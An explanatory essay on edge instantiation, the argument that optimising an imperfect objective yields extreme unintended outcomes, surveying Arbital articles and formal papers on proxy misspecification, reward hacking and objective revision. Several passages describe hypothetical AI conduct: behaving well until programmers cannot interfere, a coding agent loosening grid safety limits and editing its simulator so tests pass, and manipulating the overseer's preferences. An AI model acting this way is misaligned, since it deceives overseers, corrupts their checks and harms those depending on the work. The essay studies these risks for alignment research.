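# Does edge instantiation require a fixed, explicit utility function?

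## What edge instantiation claims and what the objection denies

Edge instantiation is a hypothesised failure of goal-seeking AI, studied in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people want. A system that searches hard for the best way to meet an imperfect goal settles on an extreme solution that its designers did not intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed the idea on Arbital, a site for explanatory articles, and last edited his article *Edge instantiation* there in March 2016.

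Critics think the argument applies to a kind of AI that nobody builds. It seems to assume a single goal that a programmer typed in, whereas today's systems get their behaviour from training on huge amounts of text and then from repeated correction. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes models that pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from the human writing they first train on. On his account, later training mostly selects among those motivations and does less to fix the model on a new goal. If so, it's hard to say what such an AI would take to an extreme.

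Some terms are needed to state the dispute. An objective is a standard for ranking results, such as more crops or fewer late trains. A utility function is an objective in precise form: a rule U that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Maximising U means picking, out of everything within reach, the option with the highest number. Since plans have uncertain results, the theory works with averages. If a plan π leads to outcome o with probability P(o | π), its expected utility is

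E[U | π] = Σ P(o | π) · U(o),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. An expected utility maximiser picks the plan with the largest sum. A 90% chance of an outcome worth 10, with nothing otherwise, scores 9 and so beats a certain 8.

This definition doesn't require anyone to have written U down. Theorists use the same mathematics to describe people, who have no such formula in their heads, though *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes that it describes people well. *Distinctions when discussing utility functions* points out that "utility function" can refer to an agent's ultimate values or to its preferences over particular actions and states. Edge instantiation concerns functions that score outcomes in the world.

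### Smiles

The first example was a response to a real proposal. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Bill Hibbard (2001) suggested building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then hard-wiring what they learn into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough machine of this kind would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces.

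The reply rests on arithmetic. Suppose the goal is to have as many smiles as possible, and anything shaped like a smile counts. If the total matter M is fixed and each smile uses an amount m, the number of smiles is M/m, so making each smile ten times smaller gives ten times as many. One smiling adult uses about 70 kilograms of matter, which could instead make 70 billion smiley faces of a microgram each. Nobody thought of size as part of the goal, yet the number of smiles is highest when each one is as small as physically possible.

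Ordinary ambiguity in a word like "smile" might lead a machine to pick an odd example by bad luck. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* makes a stronger claim, that the highest-scoring example tends systematically to be a strange one.

A companion article, Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, describes the wider pattern. A programmer considers some set of plans, finds that the plan π₁ scores highest on U and is also good by human standards, and concludes that building a U-maximiser is a good idea. But the AI searches a larger set, which contains a plan π₀ that scores higher on U and is bad by human standards. The article's example comes from a 2009 talk in which the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should seek gains in how well it can compress its sensory data. He expected this to produce science and art. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would score higher by building a device that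 encrypts long runs of ones and zeros and then reveals the key, because each key would turn apparent noise into something almost perfectly compressible. Edge instantiation adds the prediction that plans like π₀ usually lie at an extreme.

### The cauldron

The second example is about repairing a flawed utility function. Someone who wants four buckets of water in a cauldron tells an AI to fill it, and the AI floods the workshop. In the simplest version the mistake is obvious. The utility function rises with the amount of water, so 4,000 buckets score higher than four.

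The designer adds a limit: the AI may move no more than 50 kilograms of material in total. The AI uses its 50 kilograms to build other machines, which build more machines, which flood the workshop. The limit ruled out one extreme plan, so the next most extreme plan ranked highest.

So the designer drops "more is better" and instead assigns a utility of 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets and 0 otherwise. No flood can score above 1, but the AI maximises *expected* utility, which here is the probability of success. Pouring four buckets might succeed with probability 99.9%. Building spare machines that keep refilling the cauldron in case something goes wrong might raise that to 99.99%, so the AI builds them.

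The last repair is to stop maximising and have the AI accept any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.999. Four buckets and flooding the room both pass this test, so the choice between them now depends on whichever part of the system proposes plans. Arbital gives the example of a component that tries to minimise its own use of disk space and so happens to propose the flood. The AI could also meet the threshold by building a second AI that does maximise.

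The argument is stronger against the weight limit and the 0-or-1 goal than against the threshold. Under the first two, an extreme plan scores higher, which gives a reason to expect one. Under the threshold, the argument shows only that an extreme plan is allowed. A component that favours short programs might well select "pour four buckets and stop", which is a very short program.

The argument also rests on the premises that intelligence alone doesn't lead a system to want what people want (the orthogonality thesis) and that human values are too complicated to write out in full. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Richard Loosemore rejected all such scenarios as logically incoherent. He attacked the machine's supposed reasoning, which is a different objection from saying that real systems have no single written goal.

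### Why extremes turn up

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, gave the general reason in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He wrote that when a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them (k < n), it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very undesirable.

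The word "often" is needed because optimization puts no pressure on variables unconnected to the objective. The pressure comes from trade-offs. Suppose a controller divides 100 units of power between a factory and the heating of a town, and its objective counts only factory output. Each unit used for heating reduces output, so the best plan under that objective sends the town nothing. This holds even if the last few units add almost nothing to output, because any increase improves the plan's score.

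What if the objective asks for an ordinary amount of something? An Alignment Forum post, *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, works through an AI that should produce 15 widgets, with utility −(v − 15)², where v is the number it produces. The expected utility splits into two parts:

−Var(v) − (E[v] − 15)².

Once the average is 15, the second part is zero and only the variance, the spread of results around the average, can still be improved. An AI could reduce it by building excess capacity, taking over its suppliers and removing people who might interfere. This is the same kind of step as the cauldron's, from 99.9% to 99.99%. The possible gains shrink quickly, though. A typical error of two widgets scores −4 and a typical error of a tenth of a widget scores −0.01, which leaves only 0.01 to gain. A strict maximiser would still pursue that 0.01, but an agent even slightly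 reluctant to take drastic action might not, so the outcome depends a good deal on how literally the system maximises.

### Four claims inside the objection

The objection makes four claims about the objectives of real AI systems: they are learned, have several parts, depend on context and are constantly revised. All four are true of at least some current systems. Arbital lists the known ways to avoid edge instantiation. The objective could cover everything people care about, the system could at every stage avoid optimising to an extreme, or it could avoid large effects on the world in general. A claim counts against the argument only if the property it describes provides one of these solutions, or another that Yudkowsky missed.

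Learning would defeat the argument if it made the objective accurate at the extremes, where training examples are scarce. Hibbard thought it would, because a machine able to build molecular smiley faces would also recognise smiles better than any human does and wouldn't confuse the two. Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories* with a counting argument. There are 2^65,536 possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and 2 to the power of that number ways to sort them into "smile" and "not smile". Any realistic set of labelled photographs is consistent with a vast number of these sortings, some of which count the molecular faces as smiles. Which one a machine learns depends on its built-in biases.

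The counting argument shows that data alone can't settle the matter. It doesn't show that a real learner's leanings are bad, and Hibbard could fairly say that they might be close to ours. Yudkowsky's other reply is harder to answer. A machine with a perfect concept of a human smile would still wire people's faces into permanent grins. It would have learned its objective correctly, but smiles were only a measurable proxy for what Hibbard wanted. So the critic needs a learned objective that is accurate about the right thing and stays accurate under a powerful search.

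Hibbard also proposed an objective with several parts. He suggested adding predictions of health and wealth, and he warned against reducing a machine's values to "a single number". Russell's formulation allows for any number of parts, since k can be large. Adding parts helps because the objective then ignores fewer things, but it defeats the argument only if the objective omits nothing people care about and weights its parts sensibly. Alternatively, the critic could show that the parts don't combine into one score, so the system has nothing to maximise. A part that acts as a veto is not enough, because the 50-kilogram limit was a veto.

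A goal that changes with the situation can still be written as a single function, U(outcome, context), so context-dependence is a smaller difference than it sounds. Filling a cauldron is also about as narrow and local as a goal can be, and the workshop still floods. For context-dependence to support the objection, a critic has to show either that the goal lapses when the situation ends, so the system gains nothing from plans that reach beyond it, or that the search within each situation stays weak.

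Revision depends on the most conditions. Developers have to notice a bad solution while they can still correct it, the correction has to apply beyond the case they noticed, and the system must not resist. Arbital's *Context disaster* describes a scenario in which all of these conditions fail. An AI trained to produce smiles starts tickling people, and its programmers correct it. Later it works out that giving people heroin would score well, predicts that the programmers would object, and behaves well until they can no longer interfere. Hibbard revised his proposal in 2004 so that expressions of human agreement would shape the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the machine would then mass-produce things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!". The heroin scenario assumes an AI with a stable goal that it wants to protect, which the critic doubts. Without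 such a goal, ordinary debugging looks far more promising.

### What the argument assumes

The argument, as Yudkowsky wrote it, doesn't need an explicit goal. The definition covers utility functions that people might try to "formalize or teach", and one passage describes an agent that learns its idea of a smile from examples and behaves well until it gains new options. Arbital's article on unforeseen maxima refers to a "utility function (or other preference framework)" and warns that a "big complicated learned object" is no reason in itself to relax. Arbital's account of context disasters includes an example of an AI whose programmers may not know its utility function.

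Whether the goal must be fixed is less clear. Arbital's *Preference framework* defines a preference framework as a fixed algorithm that determines what an agent prefers and may change it, for example by swapping one utility function for another when someone presses a switch. The goal can then change while the rule for changing it stays fixed. This definition fits awkwardly when engineers retrain a model because users complained, since the rule is partly in the engineers' heads.

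Other passages do assume a utility function in a substantial sense. The definition of edge instantiation refers to the maximum of "the agent's utility function". The formal part of the article on context disasters assumes that the AI behaves coherently enough for an observer to treat it as having a consistent utility function. In *Magical Categories*, the machine that goes wrong is a learned classifier attached to an expected utility maximiser.

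Yudkowsky also gives a looser version, which locates the problem in any stage of a system's thinking that ranks solutions and picks one near the top. A system could contain such a stage without having an overall goal. This version covers more systems but supports a weaker conclusion, as the disk-space example showed. A ranking stage inside a system can produce odd plans, but nothing makes those plans consistently serve one aim, and the frightening scenarios depend on that consistency. Critics therefore dispute a premise the argument needs if they doubt that the system ranks outcomes consistently and searches hard for the top, but not if they only point out that nobody hard-codes the goal.

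### Objectives in training and objectives in the model

The word "objective" can also describe either the process that shapes a system or the system that results. An explicit objective is a goal someone has written into the code or the training set-up. A training objective is the signal that adjusts a model during training. Developers of language models often get this signal from a reward model, a separate model that they train on human judgements to score the language model's answers. An implicit objective is one that nobody wrote down but that describes what a system's choices tend to bring about.

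In Hibbard's design, the designer makes the learned standard the finished machine's own goal. With a language model, the reward model's scores instead change the language model's parameters during training, and the finished language model can run without the reward model. It keeps habits that scored well. Those habits might amount to pursuing a high score, pursuing something that went along with high scores in training, or not really pursuing anything. Arbital allows for the second case, with an AI that optimises for smiles because training happened to reinforce the rule "make smiles".

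Extremes can therefore arise in two places. The first is training, which is itself a search and can push a model towards whatever answers the reward model overrates, even if the model has no goals. This can happen even though the reward model is learned, because it is still a function that outputs numbers, and training still favours answers with higher numbers. The second is the finished model's own search for ways to reach some outcome. This requires the model to be goal-directed, meaning that it reliably chooses actions that bring about certain outcomes across varied circumstances. The critics' four claims are stronger here. Proponents reply that any strongly goal-directed system has an implicit objective, and some add coherence arguments, which hold that capable agents end up with consistent preferences because inconsistent ones lead to avoidable losses. Evidence about one place doesn't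 automatically apply to the other. If a chatbot flattered its users because flattery had scored well, that would show that training had gone to an edge, but not whether the chatbot was trying to achieve anything.

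## Mathematical models of objectives that are incomplete, multi-part or revised

Training and a finished model's own planning are different searches, but the same mathematics covers both because each looks for results that a function ranks high. A function has the same highest point whether a programmer wrote it or a network learned it. The search's result also depends heavily on the function's shape and on how far the search goes before someone changes the function.

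Here is an invented example. A planner has 100 units of resources to divide among four goods: food, medicine, schooling and roads. True utility is the sum of the square roots of the amounts,

U = √x₁ + √x₂ + √x₃ + √x₄, with x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ = 100.

Square roots give each good diminishing returns. The first unit of a good adds 1 to U and the hundredth adds about 0.05. The best plan is therefore an even split, 25 units of each good, which gives U = 4 × 5 = 20.

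Suppose the planner gives the job to an agent whose proxy is √x₁ + √x₂, which leaves out schooling and roads. The agent puts 50 units into each of the first two goods and nothing into the others, and U falls to 14.1. If the proxy instead includes all four goods but is linear, such as 1.01x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄, the agent puts all 100 units into food and U falls to 10. With any linear proxy that weights one good above the rest, the agent puts everything into that good, however many goods the proxy includes.

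The 1% error in the weight hardly matters if the proxy keeps its square roots. The agent then gives food 25.4 units and each of the other goods 24.9, and U stays within 0.001 of 20. Even doubling the weight on food only lowers U to 18.9. The linear proxy included every good but did worse than a proxy that ignored half of them, so a critic who argues that real objectives have many parts must also show that those parts have diminishing returns.

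### Objectives that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a general model of objectives that omit some of what a person values. A state of the world is a list of L attributes, s = (s₁, …, s_L), and the person's utility U(s) rises with each of them. A resource constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so once the constraint is reached, increasing one attribute requires decreasing another. Each attribute i has a floor bᵢ below which it can't fall. The person gives a robot a proxy that rises with J of the attributes and ignores the rest, where J is smaller than L. The robot moves the world gradually through possible states and eventually raises the proxy as high as it can go. The model assumes nothing else about the robot, so the results hold for any optimisation method that meets these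 conditions.

They first prove that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If schooling were still above its floor, the robot could cut it slightly and spend the freed resources on food, which would raise the proxy, so the process wouldn't have settled. The proof holds for every continuous proxy that rises with the attributes it includes, regardless of where the proxy came from.

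Ending at a floor may be harmless if the floor is high enough. The paper's main theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition for lower floors to make the outcome arbitrarily bad. The condition is that, for every utility level u, the possible states at least as good as u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. When this holds, for any u, however low, there is a floor low enough that optimising the proxy leaves the person at u or below. Diminishing returns in everything people value are enough to satisfy the condition, provided that U and C are both sums of separate terms for each attribute and that an extra unit of anything always uses up at least some minimum amount of the resource.

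That theorem depends heavily on the low floor. In the four-goods example no good can fall below zero, so the loss stops at 14.1. The loss can be much larger if a good can go negative, as a bank balance can. For example, if two goods share 100 units and x units of either good are worth 1 − e^(−x/10), an even split is worth about 2. If the proxy ignores the second good, and that good has a floor of −50, the agent runs it down to −50 and utility drops to about −146. Utility falls without limit as the floor is lowered.

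Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their result with a content recommender that has four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the attributes, and their squares may add up to at most 100. This doesn't quite meet the theorem's assumptions, because a sum of squares rises with an attribute only while the attribute is positive. When the proxy covers revenue and engagement quality, utility rises, levels off and then falls to a net loss, and every other pair of attributes also ends in a net loss. Substituting x = s² for each attribute s turns this into the four-goods example, so the loss stops at a moderate level here too. Whether the loss can be "arbitrarily bad" therefore depends on how far the neglected things can fall in the real world, which the mathematics can't settle.

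One remedy is to let the robot's instructions refer to the whole state. The robot must keep every omitted attribute at its present value, and its proxy is the true utility function with those values filled in. Any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in true utility. But the robot has to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down. Arbital's 50-kilogram limit on the cauldron was a crude attempt at this, but it limited the wrong quantity.

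An objective can also include too much. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) constructed a simple case in which a reward function slightly mixes up what a person wants for its own sake with what they want as a means. Optimising it gives very poor results by the person's real standard. They argue that a common way of learning rewards can cause this mixing.

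### Errors in a learned score

A reward model trained on human judgements makes scattered errors, whereas the proxies above ignore some things completely. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analysed when those errors ruin the result. They write a response's score as V + X, where V is its true value and X is the error. Developers usually also penalise the language model for drifting from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

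Whether the penalty helps depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. If its errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the error grows, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average score and arbitrarily small drift whose true value is no better than the starting model's. Such a policy behaves normally nearly all the time and very occasionally produces something the reward model scores far too highly.

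An invented example shows why the penalty misses this. A policy that produces a response scoring one million once in every 100,000 tries adds 10 to its average score. If the starting model produces such responses with probability 10⁻¹², as a heavy tail might allow, the KL divergence is only about 0.00015. If the tail is exponential and the starting probability is e^(−1,000,000), the divergence is about 10, so the penalty is about as large as the gain.

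When errors and true values are independent and both have light tails, Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite result. As developers relax the penalty, the true value of the best policy grows without limit, as long as true value has no upper bound. They concede that errors and true values don't seem to be independent in practice. A bounded reward function also rules out the heavy-tailed failure, and the reward models they tested looked light-tailed. This helps the critics, since it describes a class of imperfect learned objectives that a strong optimiser can safely pursue. But settling for "good enough" can still fail. If a system picks at random among all options above a threshold, sufficiently heavy-tailed errors still eliminate the gain in true value as the threshold rises.

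### How much a designer would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, measure how much information a safe objective must contain. A designer has a true reward r* that gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. The agent knows how the environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward r̂. The proxy can be code, a network fitted to people's choices, a score derived from a written constitution, or a mixture of these. Both rewards are "consequentialist" because they depend only on the outcome, whereas an objective that trains a system to imitate human actions scores the actions themselves.

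They define catastrophe using two benchmarks. The "contemporary value" is the best average result a policy can achieve without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. Their example is a humanoid robot with an untrained network, which falls over and lies there. The "primordial value" is the best average result a highly capable agent can achieve when it optimises a reward function unrelated to the designer's. They expect this to be much lower, because a capable agent would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary standard. They set a safety threshold V† between the two benchmarks and count any result below it as a catastrophe.

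Their main theorem sets a minimum on the bits of information about r* that the proxy must carry if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · KL(V† ‖ q).

Here p is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, for whichever outcome has the highest average. The value q is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. The last factor is the KL divergence between two coin flips that land heads with probabilities V† and q, and it reflects how much information it takes to pick out a single safe outcome. The formula includes the factor 1/p because that outcome is probably out of reach, so the proxy must also rank a long list of safe alternatives correctly.

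With invented values of V† = 0.5, q = 0.01 and p = one in a billion, the bound is about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes. That is a lot of human feedback, but collecting it is conceivable. Making q a million times smaller raises the bound only about fivefold, whereas making p a thousand times smaller raises it a thousandfold. Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for a coding agent that runs a company's software, where describing one outcome might take terabytes and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

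The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are statistically independent, so an agent that learns one outcome is good learns nothing about a nearly identical one. Real learners generalise all the time, and a second theorem partly allows for this by sorting outcomes into groups, with perfect generalisation within a group and none between groups. The bound keeps its form, but p becomes the chance of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that p stays tiny if similar outcomes are reachable in the same environments. This is probably the most disputable step. If "the power grid runs much as it did yesterday" counts as one group, an agent can reach it in almost any environment, so p is close to 1 and the bound falls to a few bits. Yudkowsky's counting argument about smiles had the same gap, because its conclusion depended on how the learner groups cases it hasn't seen.

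In their power-grid example, a utility company's coding agent has a proxy objective based on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The company could patch either trick after noticing it, as the cauldron's owner did after each flood, but nobody can list all such tricks in advance.

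The result is further limited to agents that maximise without restraint. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, however few bits the designer can communicate, some proxy combined with some limited amount of optimisation beats the contemporary value, provided that the best uninformed policies can differ in merit. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, shows that a suitable amount of optimisation exists but not how to find it. The result for unrestrained agents also assumes that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. The paper's abstract extends the results to any objective that modern AI development produces, but its conclusion notes that developers usually stop training early and deploy a system with frozen parameters, which doesn't explicitly optimise anything at that point. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such a system behaves as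 if it did.

### Several aims in one sum

General-purpose models don't have a single training objective. Developers train them in stages, as *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes, and each stage has its own objective and a penalty for straying from the stage before. When developers pursue several aims at once, they often give each aim a weight and add up the results. This is scalarisation. For aims z₁, …, z_m and positive weights w₁, …, w_m, the weighted-sum method described in *ParetoChat* (2026) picks the option that maximises

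w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_m z_m.

An option is undominated if no alternative does better on one aim without doing worse on another. Any option that maximises a weighted sum of the aims, with positive weights, is undominated. The reverse holds only under a convexity condition, which *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) states for engineering design. Roughly, for any blend of two achievable results, some achievable result must be at least as good. Every undominated option then maximises some weighted sum, so anyone who picks one chooses as if maximising a single number, even if they have no such number in mind.

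Efficiency does little to determine how extreme an outcome is, so this helps the proponents less than it seems to. In the four-goods example, giving all 100 units to food is undominated, because any change takes some food away. The even split is also undominated. An efficient system could choose either allocation or anything between them.

Maximizing a weighted sum of aims can select extreme options when the set of achievable trade-offs is not convex. Suppose three options score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on two aims. The middle option is undominated. With weight w on the first aim and 1 − w on the second, the options score 10w, 4 and 10(1 − w). The middle one wins only if w is at most 0.4 and at least 0.6, which is impossible. *ParetoHqD* (2025) raises this problem for language models, where a weighted sum selects only the endpoints if the frontier of achievable trade-offs curves inward.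 A developer who merges two reasonable aims can therefore get a model that serves one and neglects the other. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) addresses this by changing the weights during training.

Randomising restores convexity. If the agent flips a coin between (10, 0) and (0, 10), it averages (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both aims. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, assume that an agent may mix policies and prove that a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises some weighted sum of expected utilities. The complete class theorem, one of the coherence arguments, rests on similar geometry. Someone who needs both aims met this time would still prefer (4, 4) to a coin flip, but that preference also fits a single function, such as the smaller of the two scores. *Necessary and sufficient conditions for Pareto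 efficiency in robust multiobjective optimization* (2013) shows more generally that every undominated option is optimal for some increasing function of the aims. So an objective with several parts can still be a single function, though not always a weighted sum.

Critch and Russell also give a case in which the weights must change. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake and 20 from half. Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it's red and to Bob when it's green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is more than the 20 from sharing. A robot with fixed weights won't do this, because it gives Alice the whole cake only if her weight is at least two thirds, and gives Bob the whole cake only if her weight is at most one third. To follow this policy,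 the robot has to shift weight towards whoever predicted the colour better.

Critch and Russell prove that this robot's policy is optimal for one fixed problem, in which a coin toss at the start decides whether Alice's or Bob's beliefs are correct. From outside, the robot's objective looks context-dependent because its priorities change with what it sees, but this sort of context-dependence is compatible with pursuing a single goal as hard as possible.

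### Aims that resist merging

Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argued that some aims should not go into one function at all. His main evidence comes from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. He uses a theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, which runs in four steps:

1. Start with a population of people with excellent lives. Make them slightly happier and add a very large number of people whose lives are barely worth living. This doesn't make things worse.
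2. Give everybody the same low level of welfare, a little above that of the newcomers. For a large enough number of newcomers, this is at least as good, because it removes the inequality.
3. Make everybody slightly better off, while their lives remain barely worth living. This is better.
4. But some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living.

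Many people find each step plausible, but together the steps form a cycle. A utility function ranks outcomes by number, and a numerical ranking can't contain a cycle, so no utility function respects all four principles. A system that maximised total well-being would follow the first three steps to an enormous population of barely tolerable lives, a clear example of an extreme solution.

Eckersley argues that adjusting the weights doesn't help. If a designer adds total and average well-being with an exchange rate that suits the present population, and technology later allows a far larger one, the total becomes so large that the average no longer affects the choice. Learning doesn't help either, because the theorem applies at every stage of training to a network that learns from human feedback and outputs a single ranking. Eckersley's argument therefore counts against explicit utility functions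 and also against the learned ones that their critics often recommend.

A philosopher can resist the argument by giving up one of its principles, and some accept the enormous population. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a contested choice into a powerful system. An engineer can object that a system with a narrow job never ranks whole populations. Eckersley answers that hospitals and public agencies already trade length of life against quality of life on a small scale, and that researchers have found similar impossibility results for fairness. *Take Goodhart Seriously* makes the related claim that even one person rarely has a coherent implicit utility function for a developer to capture.

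He proposes objectives that allow for uncertainty. A partial ordering can rank some pairs of outcomes and leave others incomparable. To break a cycle, it must leave at least two comparisons open, because if only one were open, the others would settle it. Alternatively, the system can assign a probability to each comparison. Any consistent ranking breaks at least one of the four principles above, so the probabilities of breaking them add up to at least 1, and at least one is 1/4 or more. For a cycle of n + 1 principles, at least one is 1/(n + 1) or more.

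A partial ordering removes the pressure towards an extreme because it doesn't rank the extreme option highest, but it doesn't forbid that option. If the planner in the four-goods example only ranks one split above another when the first provides more of some good and no less of any, then every split that uses all 100 units is incomparable with every other, including the one that puts everything into food. The choice among them depends on the rule for breaking ties. Eckersley lists several, including doing nothing, choosing at random and asking a person. Choosing at random would sometimes pick something close to the extreme, while asking a person who is paying attention would not.

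Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower other agents. He conjectures that agents with uncertain objectives won't, unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. That exception may be larger than it looks, because people who can switch a system off threaten nearly every objective it might have.

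### Revising the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is to let the person check the state of the world at regular intervals and then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off. Without further assumptions, this achieves nothing. The robot might destroy a great deal of schooling for a tiny gain in food, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

They therefore assume an efficient robot, which takes from omitted attributes only when this serves the proxy. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a little more of it, relative to the resources it uses up. If the proxy contains the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, and these are strictly higher than the rest, then near the current state every gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility. The person can keep updating the proxy in this way, provided that the robot stays in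 that neighbourhood between reviews. If the robot also holds the omitted attributes constant and the person always includes the most and least sensitive ones, the process converges to the best possible state. This convergence result requires diminishing returns in a strict mathematical sense (U concave and C convex).

The four-goods example shows how much depends on speed. Start from the even split with a square-root proxy for food and medicine, and let the agent take 5 units a step from each of the other two goods. After one step the amounts are 30, 30, 20 and 20, and U is 19.9. Schooling and roads are now the more sensitive goods, so the planner switches the proxy to those two, and the next step brings U back to 20. At that point all four sensitivities are equal, no proxy can improve matters, and the planner should stop. Without revision, the loss grows slowly and then quickly:

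| Steps without revision | Each included good | Each omitted good | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 19.9 |
| 2 | 35 | 15 | 19.6 |
| 3 | 40 | 10 | 19.0 |
| 4 | 45 | 5 | 17.9 |
| 5 | 50 | 0 | 14.1 |

Reviewing twice as often halves the step and cuts the first loss from about 0.1 to 0.025. An agent that moves 25 units a step reaches 14.1 before any revision. The planner could reverse that move in the model, but a country that has gone without schooling or roads for a while may not recover fully. The formal case for revision therefore assumes a slow optimiser, reversible losses and a person who knows which goods have become scarce.

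The last assumption is the easiest to relax. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) learn the corrections from human comparisons. They train an agent on the current proxy, show people its behaviour next to that of a safe reference policy, and ask which is better. They use the answers to learn a correction term, add it to the original proxy and repeat. The method concentrates on behaviour that the proxy overrates, since a proxy may need only a few corrections to become usable. For a variant of the method, they prove a limit on the total shortfall from ideal behaviour over the whole process, which matches the limits for earlier preference-based methods up to constant factors. The proof covers small, discrete environments in which true value is a linear function of known features. People also have to see the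 bad behaviour before they can correct it, which is acceptable in a simulator but less so on a real power grid. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies a related idea to language models, retraining the reward model as the language model drifts away from the reward model's training data.

Revising an objective also lets an AI optimise by influencing the person who revises it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models a setting where the standard of evaluation can change over time and the AI's actions can affect how it changes. In this setting, existing alignment techniques can systematically reward the AI for influencing people in questionable ways. For instance, the planner's agent could persuade the planner that roads don't matter. The planner would then leave roads out of every later proxy and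 report being satisfied, without the agent ever resisting a correction.

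## Arguments over whether a strongly goal-directed system has an implicit objective

All of these models give the agent a function to maximise. A finished language model contains no such function that anyone wrote. Proponents of edge instantiation reply that a capable enough system has an objective anyway. Put together from several writers, their reply goes like this:

1. Developers are trying to build AI systems that can finish long, difficult projects in the real world without supervision.
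2. Such projects go wrong in ways nobody can predict, so a system that finishes them must keep steering towards the same outcomes when its plans fail.
3. A system that keeps steering towards the same outcomes has an implicit objective, even if nobody wrote one down.
4. That objective will leave out, or wrongly weigh, some of what people care about.
5. A strong search for the best way to meet such an objective tends to end at an extreme.

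If all this holds, the systems that developers most want to build will tend towards extreme solutions, even though nobody hard-coded a goal.

If "implicit objective" just means whatever a system's choices tend to bring about, then any system that steers steadily has one by definition. But a search needs a score that ranks every available option, including options that never came up in training. A thermostat tends to bring about a temperature of 20 degrees, though it doesn't rank ways of heating a house. Critics mostly object to inferring such a ranking from what a system tends to bring about.

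### How many goals, and which systems

Critics often complain that the argument depends on a "monomaniacal" machine that cares about one thing, such as paperclips. Yudkowsky answers that the number of things an AI wants is irrelevant, and that one goal is just easier to explain. Suppose a superintelligence values each paperclip at 2, each staple at 3 and each giant mechanical clock at 1,000, and has a hundred other terms that level off at different rates. It would treat people just as badly, because none of the terms is about people.

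The arithmetic of the four goods supports his view up to a point. Suppose an AI divides 100 units of matter among a hundred things, and the value of each grows with the square root of its amount. To maximize the total, the AI gives each thing one unit. If human welfare isn't on the list, it gets nothing, however long the list is. If it is on the list, it gets 1% of the matter, and 1% of the matter in a galaxy is vastly more than people have now. The length of the list doesn't matter by itself, but it matters enormously which things are on it and, as the linear proxy for the four goods showed, how the value of each grows with its amount.

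Yudkowsky thinks there is practically no chance that human welfare ends up among an AI's goals. He compares it to the chance that monkeys type Shakespeare, and adds that training on human writing could multiply the chance many times over and still leave it negligible. The comparison treats an AI's goals as nearly random. If Amodei is right that models start with a wide range of humanlike motivations, their goals are far from random.

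Critics also point to today's chatbots, which don't look like maximisers of anything. One reply in the online debate is that the argument concerns only generally intelligent systems that can reshape the world on their own, as people can, but better. AI companies are trying to build such systems, so on this view a harmless model shows only that they haven't succeeded yet. The argument doesn't apply to simpler AI systems, such as a hand-written program that controls the enemies in a shooting game, which nobody expects to take over the world.

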